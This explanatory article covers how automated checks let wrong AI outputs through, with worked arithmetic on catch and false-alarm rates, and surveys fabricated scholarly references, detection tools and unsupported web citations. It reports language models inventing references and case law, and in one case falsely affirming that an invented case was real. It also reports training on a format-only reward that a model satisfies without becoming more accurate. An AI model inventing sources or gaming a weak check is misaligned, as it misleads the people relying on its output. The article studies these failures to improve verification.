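# Outputs that pass every check and are still wrong

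## What a check can and cannot show

Companies and researchers who use AI models seldom read everything the models produce. Instead, they use programs that automatically accept or reject each output. Most of these checks test whether an output has the right form, agrees with itself, or respects known rules and data, and a wrong output can pass all of these tests. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the transcript of a meeting about a new product. The target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a language model filling in a data record from the transcript entered "25 to 35". The record was valid JSON (a common text format for data) with the right field name and type of value, so every format check accepted it. Finding the mistake required comparing the record with what people had said in the meeting.

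Such mistakes are not rare. On the benchmark's 5,000 text records, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met the required format 99.97% of the time but got the whole record right only 48.6% of the time.

### Correct outputs and passing outputs

A *hard constraint* is a condition that every correct output must meet, so any output that breaks it is wrong. An age range that starts at 35 and ends at 15 breaks one. A *consistency check* tests an output against itself, other outputs, fixed rules or the input data, without using a known right answer. Many consistency checks enforce hard constraints, but some do not. If two models give different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone is not enough to identify which. A *reference check* tests an output against an independent record of the truth, such as a library catalogue or a measured structure. Singh and colleagues could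 count the wrong records because people had written and reviewed an answer key.

Of all the outputs a model could produce for a task, the correct ones form a set C, and the ones that pass the check form a set P. If the check enforces only hard constraints, every correct output passes, so C lies inside P. Passing is then necessary for being correct, but it is not sufficient, because P nearly always contains wrong outputs too. A wrong output that passes every check is called an *undetected error*.

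Suppose a stricter check on the age range requires two different whole numbers from 0 to 100, the smaller one first. 5,050 pairs would pass, and only one of them is right. Adding more hard constraints shrinks P. A rule that both numbers must occur in the transcript might have rejected "25 to 35", since nobody in the meeting gave 25 as an age limit and the number may not occur there. But the same rule would accept a pair that the model took from a price and a date. However many hard constraints a developer adds, C stays inside P, and passing proves that an output is correct only if the two sets are identical. If a check is not a hard constraint, part of C lies outside P, so the check also rejects some correct outputs.

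The picture shows which errors are possible, but not how often they happen. A model might produce one of the 5,049 wrong pairs half the time or almost never, and the only way to find out is to measure.

### The test oracle problem

A check that passed every correct output and rejected every incorrect one would solve the problem, but building one is usually impractical. Software testers faced this problem long before language models. They call a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour a *test oracle*. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that for many programs no oracle exists, or none that is practical to use. People often write a program because they don't already know the answer it will compute.

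Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) formalize this in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* with a "ground truth" oracle G that always gives the right answer. They add that nobody can know G except in the most trivial cases. A real oracle D is *complete* if every correct output passes it (G implies D, so C is inside P) and *sound* if every output that passes it is correct (D implies G, so P is inside C). A check that enforces only hard constraints is complete by definition, but it is sound only in the rare case where the constraints determine the answer.

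Testers therefore fall back on partial oracles. If they have a *specification*, a written or formal statement of what an output should do or say, they test the parts a machine can evaluate. Without one, they can still look for crashes or compare the program with an older version. They can also use metamorphic testing, running the program on related inputs and comparing the results. On a map of two-way streets, for example, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A, so a route planner that gives two different distances has a bug. But a planner that leaves half the streets off its map, in both directions, always passes this test, even though many of its routes are too long. When the partial oracles run out, a person has to look at the output, which is the expensive step automation was supposed to remove.

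*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats every oracle as a decision aid that can mislead the tester in two ways. The essay calls it a miss when the tester believes the program passed although it did something wrong, and a false alarm when the tester believes it failed although it behaved properly.

### The arithmetic of one check

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a check rejects. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The *residual error rate* is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and it is the rate that matters to anyone who relies on the accepted outputs.

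Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and a check catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones. Of the 100 wrong outputs, 40 pass. Of the 900 right ones, 855 pass. The check accepts 895 outputs in all, and 40 of them, or 4.5%, are wrong. In general, if w is the share of outputs that are wrong before checking, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

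residual error rate = w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f)].

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the gain from a check as the share of accepted outputs that are correct minus the share of all outputs that are correct. Here the gain is 95.5% minus 90%, or 5.5 percentage points.

The same check leaves very different residual error rates when errors are rarer or commoner:

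| Wrong before the check, per 1,000 | Accepted | Wrong among the accepted | Residual error rate | Share of rejected outputs that are really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 939 | 8 | 0.9% | 20% |
| 100 | 895 | 40 | 4.5% | 57% |
| 500 | 675 | 200 | 29.6% | 92% |
| 800 | 510 | 320 | 62.7% | 98% |

Passing the check multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by (1 − c)/(1 − f), whatever the odds were before, where c is the share of wrong outputs the check catches and f is the share of correct outputs it rejects. With c = 0.60 and f = 0.05, that factor is about 0.42. Judging how far to trust an accepted output therefore requires knowing how often the model errs as well as the check's catch rate.

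The last column matters to the people who review rejected outputs, because when errors are rare, most rejections are false alarms. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of tools that flag invented references, reports that about 16% of the best independent tool's flags are correct when 2% of references are invented.

A check can also enforce a genuine hard constraint and still catch few wrong answers. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, gave grade-school maths problems to a small model with about a billion parameters. A format check accepted 94.2% of the model's answers, though only 18.3% of all its answers were right. No right answer failed the check, so the false alarm rate was zero. But nearly all the wrong answers were also well formed, so the catch rate works out at about 7%. The share of wrong answers was 81.7% before the check and 80.6% among the accepted answers.

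The table holds the catch rate fixed while the share of errors changes. In practice, as models improve and make fewer errors, checks tend to catch a smaller share of them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on the same short programming tasks with the same fixed tests. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o, so the catch rate fell from 98.5% to 69%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a check whose catch rate dropped from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers improved. A catch rate measured on last year's model therefore needs to be measured again on a newer one.

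### What a second check adds

Suppose two checks each catch 60 of 100 wrong outputs, and users accept only outputs that pass both. If the checks miss errors independently of each other, the second catches 60% of the 40 errors the first missed, leaving 16. If both checks miss the same errors, all 40 remain. With the same catch rates, each check could also catch every error the other misses, leaving none.

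False alarms also accumulate. If two checks each independently reject 5% of correct outputs, together they reject 9.75%. If the second check also misses the same errors as the first, 40 of the about 852 outputs that pass both are wrong. That error rate of 4.7% is slightly worse than the 4.5% with one check.

Measurements suggest that language models acting as judges miss many of the same errors. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. On average the judges accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. If they had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would have got past at least six judges, but a third did. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one made no useful difference, since acceptance rose slightly for both wrong answers (from 50.7% to 53.4%) and right ones.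 On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, however, the same majority vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models, working as judges, carry about as much information as two independent votes.

Overlap also arises between the judge and the model that wrote the answer. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of tasks and found that checking helped least when a model judged its own answers. It helped more when the judge came from a different model family, and the gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. A second check's standalone catch rate therefore gives little idea of what it will add. The useful figure is its catch rate on outputs the first check has accepted.

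### Selecting outputs that pass

So far the check has only filtered a fixed batch of outputs. Developers often also use it to choose among outputs or to train the model that produces them, and both uses change which errors remain.

In the worked example, the check cannot detect any of the 40 surviving errors, so running it again catches none of them if it always gives the same verdict on the same output. If the developer replaces each rejected output by asking the model again until something passes, this removes only the detectable errors. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that this method has a maximum accuracy that more computing cannot raise, because each new attempt has the same chance as the last of being wrong and still passing.

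Iyengar gives the exact formula for a developer who makes N attempts at a task and submits one of the accepted outputs at random. If a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

For a hard task that the model gets right 10% of the time, the check from before gives a = 0.095 and s = 0.455. One attempt succeeds 9.5% of the time. Five attempts raise that to about 20%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 21%. After 50 attempts, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one answer is correct, but the check cannot distinguish it from the wrong answers that also pass.

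Differences in task difficulty make the effect stronger. Easy tasks yield an accepted output within a few attempts, so outputs accepted later come mostly from tasks where correct answers are rare, as in the bottom row of the table above. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) derived this in *Mining or Synthesis?* from the same formula, assuming no false alarms. They then had human experts review maths solutions that an automatic check had accepted. The experts found 28% of the accepted solutions wrong where two attempts had been enough to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, 35% where it had taken three or four attempts, and 49% where it had taken five to eight. These figures count lucky guesses, where faulty reasoning ends in the right answer, as wrong.

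Hou's format check did little to identify correct answers. Choosing among 32 answers to each problem by format alone gave 21.3% correct, against 20.9% with no selection and 77.2% with a perfect check. Hou then trained the model with the format check as its only reward. The model learned the format but improved only a little at arithmetic. The share of well-formed answers reached 97%, while accuracy rose from 18.3% to 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in another. Training with the true grader reached 44.4%.

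A noisy reward did far less harm. When Hou reversed 10% of the true grader's verdicts at random, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain. Gupta and Joshi find the same contrast across their 58 studies. This makes sense because a model can learn to produce any feature of an answer that regularly earns acceptance, and random errors don't consistently reward any feature. These experiments are small or simplified, and a reward that tests only form is an extreme case. Still, a catch rate measured before training is weak evidence about the errors that remain afterwards.

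### Reading the published figures

Studies of checks use the same words for different quantities, and "false positive" causes the most confusion. In Iyengar's paper, the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that pass, which is 100% minus the catch rate. In *HALLMARK*, where a "positive" is a flagged reference, it is the false alarm rate. Stroebl and colleagues use the term when reporting a trend in the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is the residual error rate.

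The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. On much the same programming tasks, Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of accepted programs are wrong when the model is weaker, while Iyengar found that tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when the model is stronger. These findings can both be right. Suppose a weak model solves 10% of tasks and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, while a strong model solves 90% and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are then wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

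Researchers often use a stronger check to decide that an output is wrong, but that check has faults of its own. For code, they commonly call a program wrong if it passes a short set of tests but fails a longer one. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes programs that all passed a benchmark's full tests and then gave different outputs on new inputs, so some errors go uncounted. Longer tests can also reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one benchmark's original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that longer tests rejected, and inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong.

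Answer keys have similar problems. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their text records still contained errors after review, and their exact matching counts "United States" as wrong where the key has "American". The 48.6% for GPT-5.4 is therefore probably too low. Rao and colleagues had human experts and two language models judge accepted solutions. In the hardest group, the experts found 49% wrong, while one model found 24.4% wrong and the other 12.6%.

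## Invented references in the correct format

A scholarly reference has a clearer right answer than most AI output, because the work it names either exists or doesn't, and publishers, libraries and search engines keep records of what exists. But language models write references, like all their text, by continuing familiar patterns, so they can produce a correctly formatted reference to a paper that nobody wrote. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they supplied in experiments from 2023 to 2025. Authors presumably catch some invented references before submitting a paper. Researchers can look up the references that remain, and they have done so for millions of papers.

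### One reference, field by field

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reproduces a reference from a paper accepted at EMNLP 2025, a major conference on language technology. The cited article does not exist, yet every field in the reference passes some check that a program or a hurried reviewer might apply.

| Field | Printed entry | Check it passes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
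| Authors | Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov, Alan Black | All three are real researchers in the field | They did not write this article |
| Title | "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback" | It suits the subject and sounds ordinary | No article has this title |
| Journal | Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics | It is a real and respected journal | The journal never published the article |
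| Year and volume | 2022, volume 10 | They agree, since volume 10 is the 2022 volume | The article is not in that volume |
| Pages | 1–15 | The range is valid and a normal length | The article is not on those pages |
| Link | A web address attached to the title | It opens a real paper | The paper is "Canine", about a language model that reads raw characters |

The easiest way to catch this reference is to compare the printed title with the title on the linked page. That comparison would miss an example in *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027), an audit of computing-education papers. The example's title ("Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be"), conference and DOI (a permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper) all belong to the same real paper, but the three listed authors, who are prominent in the field, did not write it. Of the 30 references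 that Denny and colleagues confirmed as fabricated, 17 paired a real title with at least some false authors, so a look-up by title alone would accept them.

### A hundred references from NeurIPS

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 invented references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The references came from a list published by GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and had its staff confirm the flagged references. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of the 53 papers on the list.

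Ansari classed 66 of the references as total fabrications, with invented authors, titles and publication details. Another 27 mix real and invented details. One of these credits a nonexistent paper to a group of power-systems engineers who did publish together in 2020. In another four, the main problem is a link or identifier that belongs to a different real paper. One more has a plausible title in the right field and is possibly credited to a researcher who works on the topic. The last two still contain placeholder text, including an author called "Firstname Lastname". A simple format check would have caught those two, so apparently nobody ran one.

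Each reference also received a secondary category. This was a borrowed identifier for 29 references, bringing the total that would pass a test of whether the link opens to 33, and a title that suits the subject for another 63. Because the coding procedure gave every reference two categories, all 100 were bound to combine several kinds of error, a result Ansari stresses. Ansari also did all the coding alone. The list contains only references that GPTZero's tool had flagged, and inventions that the tool accepted could be of a different kind.

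Some of these references may not have been new inventions. Ansari found one of them, a reference to a computer-vision paper called "Neuralrgb-d", in the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected it. The model may have learned the false reference from that preprint.

### Two audits of the scientific literature

Two teams published much larger audits in May 2026. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They extracted each reference's title, searched for it in two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found matches for 95.1% of the references. Most of the others had harmless explanations. The unmatched share fell to 2.33% after the team used a language model to set aside web pages and other non-academic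 sources, and to 1.54% after they extracted the titles again more carefully. They then found some of the remaining references through Google Scholar.

An unmatched title still doesn't prove that a reference is invented, so Zhao and colleagues did not classify individual references. The share of unmatched titles was fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They attributed that earlier level to parsing errors and gaps in the catalogues, and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science and law. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

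Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked references one at a time and reported the results in a letter to *The Lancet*. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes the procedure. The team took 2.5 million open-access papers from PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026. A program looked up the identifier attached to each reference and compared the record with the printed details. After applying several filters to remove false alarms, it searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the remaining titles. The team counted a reference as fabricated if none of them had the title, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under another identifier.

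An audit of 97.1 million references flagged 4,046 as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The program's precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the flagged references are probably false alarms. In one 2025 paper about urinary tract surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented. They fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

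Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in the archive's open-access papers over more than three years. Zhao's rate for that month is 0.27% of references, about 20 times the rate of roughly 0.013% calculated from Topaz's figures for late 2025.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in which references each team could check. Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of the total, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried a real paper's identifier. Most of the invented references are therefore probably in the excluded 23%. The team also measured how many of its flags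 were right but not how many invented references it missed, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026).

Zhao's method could instead overestimate the problem. It counts any rise in unmatched titles since 2022 as invention, so the estimate would be too high if authors had also started citing more works that the catalogues don't cover. But it misses false authors attached to real titles. Topaz's count is best read as a minimum, and Zhao's as a better guide to the scale of the problem. Both teams found that the steepest rise started in mid-2024. Neither can show that a language model wrote any particular reference, and Topaz's team also mentions paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts.

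### What moderators and reviewers let through

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how many invented references existing safeguards stop. They had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected while screening submissions before they were posted. Invented references were 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted manuscripts, but an estimated 78.8% of all invented references still passed moderation. The moderators do not set out to check references, so they probably stopped the rest because of other faults in the same manuscripts.

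Journals didn't catch most of the non-existent references either. The team found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there. This figure may be somewhat too high, because some unmatched references are presumably real works that the catalogues lack, and editors had no reason to remove those.

Reviewers could catch more invented references by spot-checking, but most affected papers contain only one or two. Suppose a paper has 42 references, about the average in Sakai and colleagues' data, and two are invented. A reviewer who looks up five at random has a 23% chance of finding at least one.

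Sakai and colleagues checked all 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. They found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference, 3.7% of papers had at least one. These are minimum figures because the team searched only for references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own venues, and stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one invented reference.

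Estimates for NeurIPS 2025 differ by more than the two large audits' methods would suggest. GPTZero's list covers about 1% of the papers it scanned. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) estimate that about one in twenty papers has two or more likely inventions. Their definition includes real titles with substantially wrong author lists, which would explain part of the difference. Their software, RefChecker, may also have raised false alarms, as it has in independent testing.

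### Looking references up

Searching a catalogue is a reference check, but it still makes errors in both directions. A program can misread the reference, or the catalogue may lack a real work, so being found in a catalogue is not a hard constraint. A reference can also match a catalogue entry in some fields and be false in others. (Whether a genuine source supports the claim it accompanies is a separate matter that no catalogue settles.)

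Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
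| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 55% | 28% |

HalRef flagged good references as often as bad ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart here. It is designed for the page layout of ACL papers, which may be why it did so badly.

Invented references are much rarer in ordinary papers than in this test. At Zhao's rate for PubMed Central, 0.27%, a batch of 10,000 references contains 27 invented ones. RefChecker would flag about 26 of them, along with more than 5,000 genuine references, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct. HalluCiteChecker would flag about 15 invented references and 2,800 genuine ones. Its flags would be correct about as often, but it would miss 12 invented references, compared with one for RefChecker. An author with 42 genuine references could expect RefChecker to flag 21 of them.

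Badalova and Mayr's test probably overstates the false alarms. The 71 good references come from only three documents, and 39 of them from a single one, so a tool that misreads the layout of one bibliography can flag dozens of good references. RefChecker also warns about small discrepancies, and counting these warnings as flags would give it a higher false alarm rate than counting only its verdicts on whether a work exists.

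A tool's accuracy also depends on the file format. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, tested Hallucinator on a set of references in which they had planted errors. When the tool had to extract references from a PDF, it flagged 99 of 579 real ones, or 17%. When it read BibTeX, a format that labels the title, authors and other fields, it flagged 31 of 1,023, or 3%. Extraction from the PDF also lost many references, and an invented reference lost this way is never checked. Hallucinator returned a verdict on only 800 of the 1,132 references with planted errors in the PDF.

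Catch rates vary between tests just as much. In Li and colleagues' test, Hallucinator caught only about a quarter of the planted errors in either format, against 88% of the problem references in Badalova and Mayr's test. Li and colleagues usually altered just one field, sometimes only the year or the venue, and Hallucinator bases its verdict on title and authors. The false-alarm rates of general-purpose chatbots vary similarly. In a test reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of the legitimate references. Its successor, GPT-5.5, flagged 6% of the legitimate references in Li and colleagues' test when they were in BibTeX format.

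Even a false alarm rate of 3% would create a lot of work. Li and colleagues' tool, CiteTracer, caught nearly every planted error in BibTeX files but wrongly flagged 34 of 1,023 real references as fabricated. At those rates, the batch of 10,000 would produce about 27 correct flags and 330 false ones. This estimate is favourable, since Li and colleagues built both the tool and the test. They also sorted doubtful references into a separate class for people to inspect, which is reasonable but adds to the manual work.

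Papers with more flags were more likely to contain an invented reference in Sakai and colleagues' audit, in which a program flagged titles missing from the catalogues and the team then checked papers by hand. Only 5% of the 2,256 papers with a single flag contained an invented reference, compared with 61% of those with four flags and all ten papers with nine or more. A conference that inspected only papers with at least four flags would check 77 papers instead of 2,950. About three quarters of those 77 would contain an invented reference, but the conference would find only 59 of the 295 affected papers.

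### Phantom detections

An unreliable checker can also distort research on how common invented references are. In January 2026 a preprint reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent surveys of language-model research could not be resolved, a figure it called the "Phantom Rate". The author later re-examined the data and withdrew that conclusion. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) explains that the original program had read the references from PDFs. It often added extra text to the end of valid DOIs, which then failed to resolve, and it extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

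The second audit used the papers' source files and didn't treat a failed look-up as proof that a work didn't exist. İlter searched again for each unresolved or partly matched reference and judged it by hand. None of the 939 "phantoms" was a fabricated reference. Among 9,012 checkable references, İlter found 13 fabrications, or 0.14%. The first audit had missed all 13, including nine in papers from which its program had extracted nothing.

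İlter's rate is of the same order of magnitude as Zhao's estimates. Nine of the 13 fabrications combine the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and two of these include the real work's arXiv number. An automated comparison of author names caught only two of the nine.

The records these tools rely on also contain errors. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the records of the ACM, a large computing society and publisher. The most common explanation, in 229 cases, was that the reference was correct in the PDF but garbled in the ACM's data file.

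Invented works also enter the catalogues. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent 2024 paper on attacking language models, which other papers had already cited. Google Scholar builds some of its entries from the reference lists of other papers, so citing an invented work can be enough to create an entry for it. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so their method would accept an invented title that enough papers had cited. Such a look-up is only a consistency check, because it compares reference lists with one another and not with an independent record. Zhao and colleagues find that entries known only from citations, with no publication behind them, have increased steeply since 2024.

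### What venues and courts now require

Several AI conferences reject papers for invented references. ICLR treats such references as a violation of its code of ethics. Li and colleagues collected examples from 647 submissions that the ICLR 2026 chairs had rejected for this reason. ACL rejected over 100 papers that it had already accepted for 2026, after a final check of their references. An automated system flagged references, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed that the cited works did not exist. The chairs wrote that invented references break the conference's ethics policy whether a person or a model wrote them. The rejected papers had to go through the normal resubmission process.

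Sakai and colleagues had argued against penalties of this kind a few months earlier. They pointed out that an author can copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model, and they preferred to give authors checking tools before submission and let them correct mistakes afterwards. The possibility of copying is a good reason not to assume fraud, but it is a weaker defence of the author's care, since anyone who had tried to open the cited paper would have found that it didn't exist.

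EMNLP plans to screen every bibliography submitted in 2026. Its contractor, GPTZero, says senior committee members will examine each flag. A single unverifiable reference may lead to rejection and bar all the authors from the 2026 and 2027 conferences. People must confirm flags before such a penalty is imposed, because at the false alarm rates above, most flagged references would be genuine. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one automated scan at about four cents per paper, so most of the expense is probably the time people spend confirming flags.

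NeurIPS has been less decisive. Its board responded to the 53 papers by saying that it was monitoring how authors use language models. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) criticizes this reply. Denny and colleagues report that arXiv has proposed lengthy bans for authors who submit fabricated references, and The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that arXiv has already introduced its first sanctions.

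Journal publishers mostly handle fabricated references case by case. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*) that it returns papers with doubtful references to their authors, and usually rejects them if the problem is more than minor. PLOS does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent. When Topaz's team did its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected published articles, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one member of the team works.

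Lawyers have made the same mistake with case law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury suit against an airline in New York, two lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", 925 F.3d 1339. The citation has the correct form for volume 925, page 1339 of the federal appeals reports, but that page belongs to a different case. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 under Rule 11 of the federal civil procedure rules, which requires lawyers to reasonably inquire into whether existing law supports their arguments. Some US judges have since issued orders requiring lawyers to disclose AI use or certify that they have checked the results.

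By November 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions worldwide in which courts had dealt with AI-invented material. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a large firm and one of the best known in New York, acknowledged that one of its court filings contained errors caused by AI hallucinations.

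## Real sources cited for claims they do not support

A catalogue look-up can confirm that a cited work exists, but not that it supports the claim. Language models can cite sources that don't support their claims even when they have just found those sources by searching the web. *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives an example. GPT-4 with web search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The source it cited covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less current.

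### Three levels of checking

A citation to a web page can fail at three levels. The link may not open, the page may be about something else, or the page may not support the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these levels with a false claim planted in a report. The claim describes a Taylor series, a standard way to approximate a function, as "a finite sum of terms" and cites an online calculus textbook.

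| Level | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Link opens | Pass | The address leads to the textbook |
| Source is relevant | Pass | The textbook covers Taylor series |
| Source supports the claim | Fail | The textbook defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum |

A source can't support a claim about a subject it doesn't cover, so every citation must be relevant. The link should almost always work too, but a good citation can fail a link check if the page has moved or the publisher blocks automated visitors.

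Even the third level only checks consistency between the claim and the cited page, which may itself be wrong. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, adds the question of whether the source is adequate for the reader's purpose, which depends on factors such as the study's design, its age and the people it covered.

### Links that lead nowhere

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether about 23,000 links from ten commercial systems led to real pages. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write a long report. The other eight were models with ordinary web search. A program requested each link and, if the link failed, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The team classed dead links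 without a saved copy as hallucinated.

Across the systems, the share of dead links ranged from 5.4% to 18.5%, and the share of hallucinated links ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the highest rate of both. Of the links from OpenAI's agent, 10.1% were dead but only 3.5% were hallucinated, so most of its dead links had once worked. However, the archive is incomplete, so the method counts a real page as hallucinated if the archive never saved it.

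Models can fix most dead links in their own citations if they have a program that tests links. When the team gave three models such a program, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10–20% of links, but 89% of a sample of these were live or blocked. Replacing a dead link with a live one still meets only the first level, because the new source may not support the claim.

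### "Cited but Not Verified"

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured all three levels for 14 models working as research agents. The models wrote their reports in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks links and headings with punctuation. A program that used no language model converted each report into a tree of its parts and found the citations, including numbered notes, footnotes and embedded links. It then split the text into sentences and paired each with its citation. Models often put a citation at the end of a passage, so the program also applied that citation to the uncited sentences before it. This rule can pair a source with a sentence it was never meant to support.

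The program downloaded each cited page and ran three yes-or-no tests on each claim and its cited page. A page failed the link test if it was missing, blocked or too slow to load. For relevance, a language model judged from up to 5,000 characters of the page whether it addressed the claim's topic. For support, a language model compared the claim's facts, numbers and dates with the page. A claim failed this test if the page contradicted it or didn't contain it, or if the model was uncertain. The team calibrated this model by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

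| Model | Runs that produced valid citations | Link opens | Source relevant | Claim supported | Most that the first two levels could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 35% |
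| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% | 24% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% | 31% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% | 60% |
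| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% | 41% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows the largest share of unsupported citations that the first two levels could have caught. For GPT-5.4, 6.3% of citations failed on relevance and 52.3% failed on support. Even if every citation that failed on relevance also failed on support, the first two levels caught 12% of the unsupported citations. Across the 11 proprietary models, the first two levels caught at most 12% to 37%, and the link test alone caught at most 11%.

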